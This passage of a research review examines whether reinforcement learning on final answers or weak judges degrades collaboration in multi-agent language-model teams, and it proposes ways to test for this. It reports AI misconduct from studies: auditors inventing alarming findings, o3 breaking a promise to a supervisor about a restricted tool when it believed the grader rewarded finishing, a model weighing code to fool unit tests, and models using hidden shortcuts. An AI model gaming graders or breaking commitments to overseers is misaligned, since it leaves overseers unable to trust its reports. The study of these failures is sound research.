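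A high correlation between score and true value does little to protect against errors of this last kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive.

All three results assume that the error doesn't depend on the true value. If so, even in the worst row of the table, the true value only falls back to what it would be without selection. Selection can do worse than that only if the errors are larger on worse candidates, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case in which the true value falls without limit. A judging model could easily make errors like that, for example if it overrated long, confident reports of failed work the most.

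### What changes with an answer key

An answer key scores each run 1 or 0, so the gap between score and true value can be very large only when the true value is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that in such cases the danger depends less on the measure than on how bad the true outcomes can get. For the coding team, that would be how much harm a program can do while passing every test.

With an accurate answer key, GRPO also stops changing the policy once every rollout passes. A cost penalty removes this stopping point because passing rollouts still differ in cost. The pruning described earlier can then continue after accuracy has stopped improving. True value is most likely to fall at this stage, because there are no further accuracy gains to make up for the lost help.

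Three different problems can lie behind a rising score:

| Problem | Score on training tasks | Better verifier, same tasks | Same verifier, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts wrong answers | Rises | Stalls or falls | Usually rises |
| The team fits its habits to the training tasks | Rises | Rises | Stalls or falls |
| The answers are right but the collaboration is poor | Rises | Rises | Rises |

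Fixed rules can also have the verifier problem, as Egashira and colleagues found with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python". Testing a team on new tasks will show whether it has only learned the old ones. But no test of final answers, however accurate, can detect poor collaboration when the answers are right.

### Training against a learned judge

The classic evidence that a score can rise while quality falls comes from learned graders. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained a grader to imitate a "gold standard" grader, then trained a language model to score well with the imitation. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and this pattern was weaker when the imitation grader was larger or was trained on more data.

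More recent work shows that how a judge compares results also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When each investigation was scored separately, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. With comparative rewards, and with harmless models making up half of the training, audit quality reached 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The realism of the investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although it had no separate reward. So a quality outside the score doesn't have to suffer if the work that raises the score also improves that quality.

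*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor* (Park, 2026), a student project at Stanford, tested a team of three agents with 8 billion parameters each. The agents discussed programming exercises in a shared chat for up to eight turns, with no orchestrator, and then submitted code. A weaker judge with 3 billion parameters read the chat and the code and gave a score between 0 and 1. Park trained the agents only on this score. Unit tests measured whether the code worked, but neither the agents nor the judge saw the results.

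Park compared three ways of dividing the reward. Under shared credit, every agent received the team's score. Under counterfactual credit, each agent received the change in the judge's score when Park regenerated that agent's contribution and left the others unchanged. Under individual grades, the judge scored each agent directly. The table shows the results on 50 new exercises after 240 training steps, averaged over five repetitions, with standard errors for the gap.

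| Team | Judge's score | Programs that passed the tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Three agents, shared credit | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Three agents, individual grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Three agents, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Counterfactual credit clearly narrowed the gap compared with the other two teams, though its lead over the single agent could be chance. This is surprising because all three rules start from the same flawed score. One possible explanation is that the judge gave much of its excess score to any plausible discussion. Regenerating one agent's messages doesn't remove that excess, so it cancels out of the agent's credit.

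As Park describes it, the update multiplies each agent's credit by the team's shared advantage. If an agent lowers the judge's score in a run that was already below average, both numbers are negative, so their product is positive and training reinforces what the agent did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about this particular rule with this pair of models than about counterfactual credit in general.

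The reported numbers show little growth in the effect with training, although Park writes that it grew. Between steps 120 and 240, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25 with individual grades, so the difference between the two rules went from 0.21 to 0.22. Park tested the teams on new exercises only at those two steps, so the results don't show whether training created the gap or the judge was that generous from the start.

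There is better evidence that the teams overfitted to the training exercises. Over the whole run, the share of training exercises they really solved rose by 0.15 with shared credit and by 0.13 with counterfactual credit. On new exercises, no team improved between steps 120 and 240, and the single agent and the team with shared credit got slightly worse.

The judge's mistakes were almost all overly high scores for failing code. Of 1,000 evaluations, 40.5 percent gave failing code a score of at least 0.5, while only 1.3 percent gave working code a score below 0.5. Failing code averaged 0.61 and working code 0.73. In one case, the judge gave 0.8 to code that failed every test and praised the team for having "iteratively improved their code through discussion and peer review".

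An answer key gives no reward for discussion that doesn't change the result, so useful discussion may disappear. A weak judge can cause the opposite problem by rewarding the appearance of discussion, which may lead agents to produce more useless discussion, much like the spurious parallelism that Moonshot had to guard against.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

If runs without the tester score better, an orchestrator can learn to drop it, even with no information that it is being trained. A more capable model may also learn to reason about the grader. One 2026 study measures this tendency, called reward-seeking, and another examines why training makes some traits more common. Both studies are about reinforcement learning in general, not coordination.

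In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learns, for instance, that graders reward one style of Python loop while users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then writes in the style it believes graders reward, the model is following the grader over the user. The test needs two copies because reading about a style might make any model use it more.

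The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model sided with the grader more and more often, while its choices between other authorities changed little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports a test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needs the tool to finish its task:

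| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the earlier one when it believes the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest when it doesn't believe this. A good score on an honesty test would therefore be weak evidence of how the model behaves under a different grader. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a related problem in four controlled environments, where ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved while models used a hidden shortcut more often.

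The trend may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, has also pointed out that o3 was almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, so we can't assume the result holds for teams. If an orchestrator did become reward-seeking, it might call the tester only when it expected someone to grade the log.

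Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, since a model can seek reward without hacking it. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a model considers writing code to fool the unit tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and so solves the problem properly.

*Physics of RL*, a toy model, suggests one pressure that could lead training to favour such a habit. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reasoning about the reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, such as sorting every run into "reward-seeking" or "not". Apollo Research's later *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more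 common.

The same reasoning could apply to ways of working together, though nobody has tested this on orchestrators. Suppose ending with a vote raises the pass rate by 2 points on each of 50 kinds of task, while calling a profiler raises it by 20 points on one kind. If whatever the orchestrator learns on one kind of task carries over to all the others, the total gain reinforcing the vote is 100 points, compared with 20 for the profiler. An orchestrator that can tell the tasks apart could learn both habits, but one that can make only a few calls and can't tell the tasks apart well might keep only the vote.

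### Has anyone measured the decline directly?

Dang et al. and Nielsen et al. tracked how their teams interacted during training, but neither measured separately whether the collaboration remained useful. Zhang et al. came closer by tracking the influence of an agent that went quiet, but their teams had no separate orchestrator.

Research on single agents that search for information shows that a direct measurement would have to separate the different sources of improvement. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divides a trained agent's improvement among four parts of its work by combining parts of the trained and untrained versions. Better search queries accounted for at most 15 percent of the gain on either of two sets of questions. The final score could not show this, because it rises whether the agent has learned to search well or only to phrase its answer correctly.

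The amount of activity is no better a guide. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares a reward for exact answers with rewards that give partial credit for overlapping words. With partial credit, the agent made fewer tool calls as its reward rose, whereas with exact matching it kept making many. In the longest run, an agent trained on partial credit answered 35.2 percent of new questions exactly right, up from 9.2 percent before training, while making fewer calls, so most of the calls it dropped were evidently unnecessary.

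The number of tool calls an agent makes can also rise and fall during training. The research agent in *SciLENS* (2026) started at about 48 calls per task. Over 1,200 training steps, that number dipped, grew, and then fell again as the agent became more efficient, while the reward rose throughout. Someone who compared only the start with the early dip would have concluded that training was teaching the agent to do less research.

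## How can one tell whether a team's collaboration is useful?

Final accuracy doesn't show how often a team failed to use a right answer that one of its members had. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 propose answers and vote until they agreed. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the team scored 87.4 percent and the best single model 85.9 percent, a lead of three questions that could easily be chance. At least one agent had the right answer on 95.5 percent of the questions, so the team answered 16 questions wrongly even though an agent was right. Better coordination couldn't have corrected all 16, because the questions are multiple choice and some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

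The number of agents working at once is also a poor measure of useful collaboration. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. It measured the average number of workers each orchestrator ran at once and the resulting speedup, which is the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained with bonuses for delegation, ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash achieved the largest speedup with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

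Saving time doesn't prove the work was useful either. If ten workers all repeat the same five-minute search, the ratio shows a tenfold saving. The most accurate orchestrator was GPT-5.4, which averaged 50.5 percent over the eight kinds of task, compared with 38.6 percent for Gemini and 32.8 percent for Kimi.

### Five tests

A better approach is to change something about the collaboration and see which results change. If the training score changes, that suggests the collaboration was contributing to the score without getting credit for it. A change only in some other result, such as how often users learn of an ambiguity, suggests the collaboration has value that the score doesn't measure.

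| Test | Uncredited contribution | Unmeasured value | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or restore an agent | Yes | Only with a second measure besides the score | A good backup looks useless |
| Replace or scramble a message | Yes | Only with a second measure | The new text may mislead the team |
| Compare with one agent given the same computation | Only for the team as a whole | Only with a second measure | The single agent may be badly set up |
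| Change a team member after training | Sometimes | Yes, for robustness and usable notes | The new member may simply be weaker |
| Score qualities that training never rewarded | Only if they also predict the score | Yes, if users care about them | A judge may reward appearances |

### Removing an agent

It is tempting to skip the removal test and assume that the agents an orchestrator calls most often matter most. Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, checked this assumption. They trained an orchestrator to choose a sequence of models from ten fixed ones with about 8 billion parameters each. The orchestrator sees the first 30 tokens of each model's answer and learns a table *C*, in which *C*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *j* should follow model *i*. They then calculated two quantities:

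popularity of model *j* = sum of *C*ᵢⱼ over all other models *i*

influence of model *i* = ‖∇ log *P*(*i*)‖

*P*(*i*) is the probability of choosing model *i*, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to a numerical summary of that model's opening words. Influence is therefore high when a small change in those words would greatly change the model's chance of being chosen. A model that is chosen often but has little influence would be chosen about as often whatever it wrote.

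The two rankings agreed only weakly. Across three benchmarks and five stages of training, the 15 rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order. Only one was statistically significant, but all were positive, and a test on only ten models can easily miss a moderate relationship.

Removing the most influential model lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on HumanEval. The loss on GSM8K is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues report a loss of 2.3 points, but the accuracy they give after the removal, 70.9 percent, is 23.1 points below the 94.0 percent they report elsewhere for a trained team.

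They also compared removing the most influential model with removing the most popular one, but measured only how much the orchestrator's choices shifted afterwards. On GSM8K, removing the influential model caused a much larger shift (1.38 against 0.11, measured as KL divergence). On HumanEval, removing the popular model caused the larger shift (0.81 against 0.30), and the difference on MMLU could be chance. So neither influence nor popularity reliably predicts the other, and the experiment doesn't show which better predicts lost accuracy. "Influence" here means influence on the orchestrator's choice of model, and a model can affect which model acts next without improving the answer. To learn which models the team's accuracy depends on, researchers would have to remove each one in turn and record the accuracy lost.

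Removing an agent can also test a team's design. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) requires a planning model to justify each role by the contribution that the team would lose without it, and deleting the role would check that prediction. If training has already eliminated an agent's help, one would have to put the agent back to test whether that help was useful.

### Replacing a message

Removing a tester takes away both its turn and its report. To find out whether the report's content matters, researchers can keep the turn but replace the report with one on a different program, or with only the sentence "The tests have finished." Trying both is more reliable, because a report on the wrong program can mislead the coder in a way the sentence alone wouldn't. If the pass rate stays the same when the coder gets only that sentence, the coder wasn't using what the tester wrote.

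In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test. They trained small teams on mathematics and programming with GRPO and rewarded every agent based on the team's final result. In one kind of team, a generator writes an answer, and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back with criticism. On mathematics, the generator gets up to three attempts of at most 5,120 tokens each.

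At 1.7 billion parameters, the trained evaluator had learned to notice unfinished answers rather than incorrect ones. It sent back about 90 percent of the wrong first attempts that had run into the length limit, but only 2 of the 99 wrong attempts that were complete. Zeng and colleagues then replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that told the generator to continue whenever it hit the limit. The rule worked about as well as the evaluator at 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but worse at 0.6 billion, where the evaluator's messages often contained the answer. Someone who only counted messages would have mistaken the evaluator for a diligent reviewer at all three sizes.

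Tian and colleagues made an even smaller change by showing the agents which model had written each answer. GPT-5's answer then won on 40.9 percent of questions, up from 29.8 percent, and ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent. The agents evidently based their votes partly on the models' names.

### Comparing with one agent

Even if all of a team's messages matter, the team may do no better than one agent using the same amount of computation. Zeng and colleagues' results show how much a team's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved. In the trained team, the generator and evaluator had separate trainable parameters.

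| System | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator, untrained | 11.3 | 28.7 | 48.2 |
| Generator and evaluator, trained together | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| One model trained alone | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| The model trained alone, in both roles | 32.8 | 48.4 | 71.9 |
| The model trained alone, voting over three attempts | 36.9 | 57.8 | 74.0 |
| The model trained alone, with three times the length limit | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |

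Training raised the team's score by 27 to 29 points, but the trained team led a single trained model by only about 8. At the two larger sizes, most of that lead disappeared once the single model could vote among several of its own answers or write a longer one, so much of what looked like review was a way around the length limit. With 4 billion parameters, the single model did about as well as the team with half the computation, averaging about 3,600 tokens for its longer answers compared with about 7,600 for the team's runs.

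The other teams did worse. In one, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem and another agent writes the final answer. At 4 billion parameters, this team solved 67.9 percent of the mathematics problems after training, while copies of a model trained alone and placed in the same roles solved 76.1 percent. On programming, the generator and evaluator beat copies of the model trained alone at the two smaller sizes and lost to them by 9 points at the largest. Zeng and colleagues trained each team only once, so differences of a few points may not repeat. Still, their advice to try the model trained alone first is sound.

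A different comparison measures what it costs agents to share a problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave a puzzle to one agent, or gave half of it to each of two copies that could exchange up to 50 messages. They define

collaboration tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair

They measured it for 11 models on 32 kinds of puzzle, without any training. Pairs nearly always did worse than a single agent, although the single agent got only one answer and one chance to revise it. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as alone. Working in pairs hurt every model most on spatial puzzles, such as mazes, and least on constraint puzzles, such as seating plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on the constraint puzzles.

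A positive tax is a good reason not to split up a problem that one agent can see whole. But it doesn't count against collaboration when the information can't be brought together, for example because there is more of it than one model can read at once.

Sun and colleagues also told the pairs to use only stated facts, ask each other for missing ones, combine both halves before deciding, and recompute the answer before accepting it. These instructions recovered 38 percent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. Developers could test a trained team the same way. If adding one line that tells workers to ask questions raises the score, the workers had not learned a useful behavior that training would have rewarded.

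### Changing a team member

Agents that train together can pick up habits that suit only each other. In the team trained by Zeng and colleagues, the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when it was likely to be right, since the evaluator would send an unfinished one back. At 4 billion parameters, the team solved about 75 percent of the problems, but only 40 percent of the generator's first attempts were correct, compared with 64 percent for the model trained alone. The generator would therefore do much worse than the model trained alone if its partner accepted every first attempt.

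The team's own score can't show this weakness, because the partner never changes during training. To measure it, researchers can swap in a worker that performs equally well alone but has never worked with the others. In a harder version, they make the swap halfway through a task and give the newcomer only the notes written so far. If the newcomer finishes as often as the original worker would have, the notes are useful. If not, the team may have been relying on shorthand or unwritten habits.

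### Scoring what training never rewarded

Researchers can also score the collaboration itself, as long as training hasn't rewarded the same scores. Sun and colleagues used a model to check each conversation for the four behaviours in their instructions. Its judgments matched those of human experts well on three behaviours and moderately on the fourth, recomputing. All four were more common in successful runs, so a fall in any of them during training would be a warning that the team was losing something that training on final answers should have preserved. The four behaviours don't capture everything a team needs, since 12.8 percent of the failed conversations showed all of them.

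Gao and colleagues also used a judge to score how well orchestrators divided tasks, assigned work and combined the results. The orchestrators were weakest overall at combining results. These scores help find bottlenecks, but agents in a well-organised run can still withhold a doubt from the user. To detect unmeasured value, evaluators also need to check whether agents share such doubts, for example by telling the user about an ambiguity they know of.

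Separate scores for process and result can also diverge. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 650 business procedures, such as passing data between Salesforce and Slack. A single model, not a team, plans the whole workflow of software calls in advance. Orchestration accuracy is the average of two scores, one for following the steps of a reference workflow and one for making the right changes to the outside systems. Final accuracy requires both the right changes and the right closing output.

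They first trained five models to imitate reference workflows, then applied reinforcement learning:

| Model | Orchestration accuracy (%) before → after reinforcement learning | Final accuracy (%) before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41.96 → 41.14 | 18.48 → 18.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.46 → 27.16 | 10.78 → 10.71 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 19.89 → 23.93 | 8.45 → 9.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.55 → 19.10 | 9.78 → 9.22 |
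| Gemma-4-12B | 17.92 → 21.66 | 8.51 → 8.54 |

Orchestration improved for three models, but final accuracy rose noticeably for only one. For Gemma-4-12B, orchestration improved by 3.7 points while final accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues calculated the reward by comparing each workflow with the reference, without running the workflow, so they were training on something close to the process score. Training on final answers could do the opposite and improve results while making the process worse, which a developer would notice only by recording both. A process score based on one reference also marks down different workflows that work just as well.

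### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct way to test whether final-answer rewards drive out useful collaboration would be to train two copies of one orchestrator with the same fixed workers and tasks. Each task would have two parts. First, the team would write a program from an incomplete request, with a simulated user available to answer questions. Then a new worker, given only the program and the team's notes, would have to extend the program.

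Both copies would run both parts under the same token limit to keep their computation equal. The first copy would earn reward only when the first program passes its unit tests. The second would also earn reward when the program meets the user's unstated preference and when the fresh worker succeeds. A third copy would get the same kind of reward as the first, but shuffled at random among the runs on each task, to show how much behaviour drifts when the reward carries no information.

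At regular points in training, researchers would test saved versions on new tasks. They would record the unit-test score and also behavior that neither objective rewards. For example, the training tasks never contain errors in the data supplied with a request, so researchers could plant some and count how often the team tells the user. They could also swap in an unfamiliar worker or replace messages with empty ones. They should choose these measures before training starts, and anyone who grades the transcripts shouldn't know which copy produced them.

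Detecting a fall in reported errors from 30 to 20 percent takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

tasks for each version under comparison, with the same error risks as in the earlier calculations. Repeating the training matters more, because 290 tasks say a lot about one trained orchestrator and little about whether the next would turn out the same way. Five repetitions per copy would be a reasonable minimum. The researchers should also compare versions with equal unit-test scores, since the copy with the broader objective may simply learn more slowly.

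| What happens as the first copy's unit-test score rises | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| It reports fewer errors than at the start, while the other two copies report about as many as before | Counts for the claim |
| It reports as many errors as before, or more | Counts against the claim |
| Reports fall just as much in either of the other copies | Counts against the narrow reward as the cause |
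| Calls and messages fall, but error reports and the fresh worker's success do not | Counts against the claim, because training removed waste |

If the outcome in the first row occurred, developers could restore the lost reports by hand to find out whether they needed better credit assignment or a broader objective. They could then repeat the experiment with a penalty for computation to measure how much of the loss of reports comes from the penalty and how much from the reward for passing.
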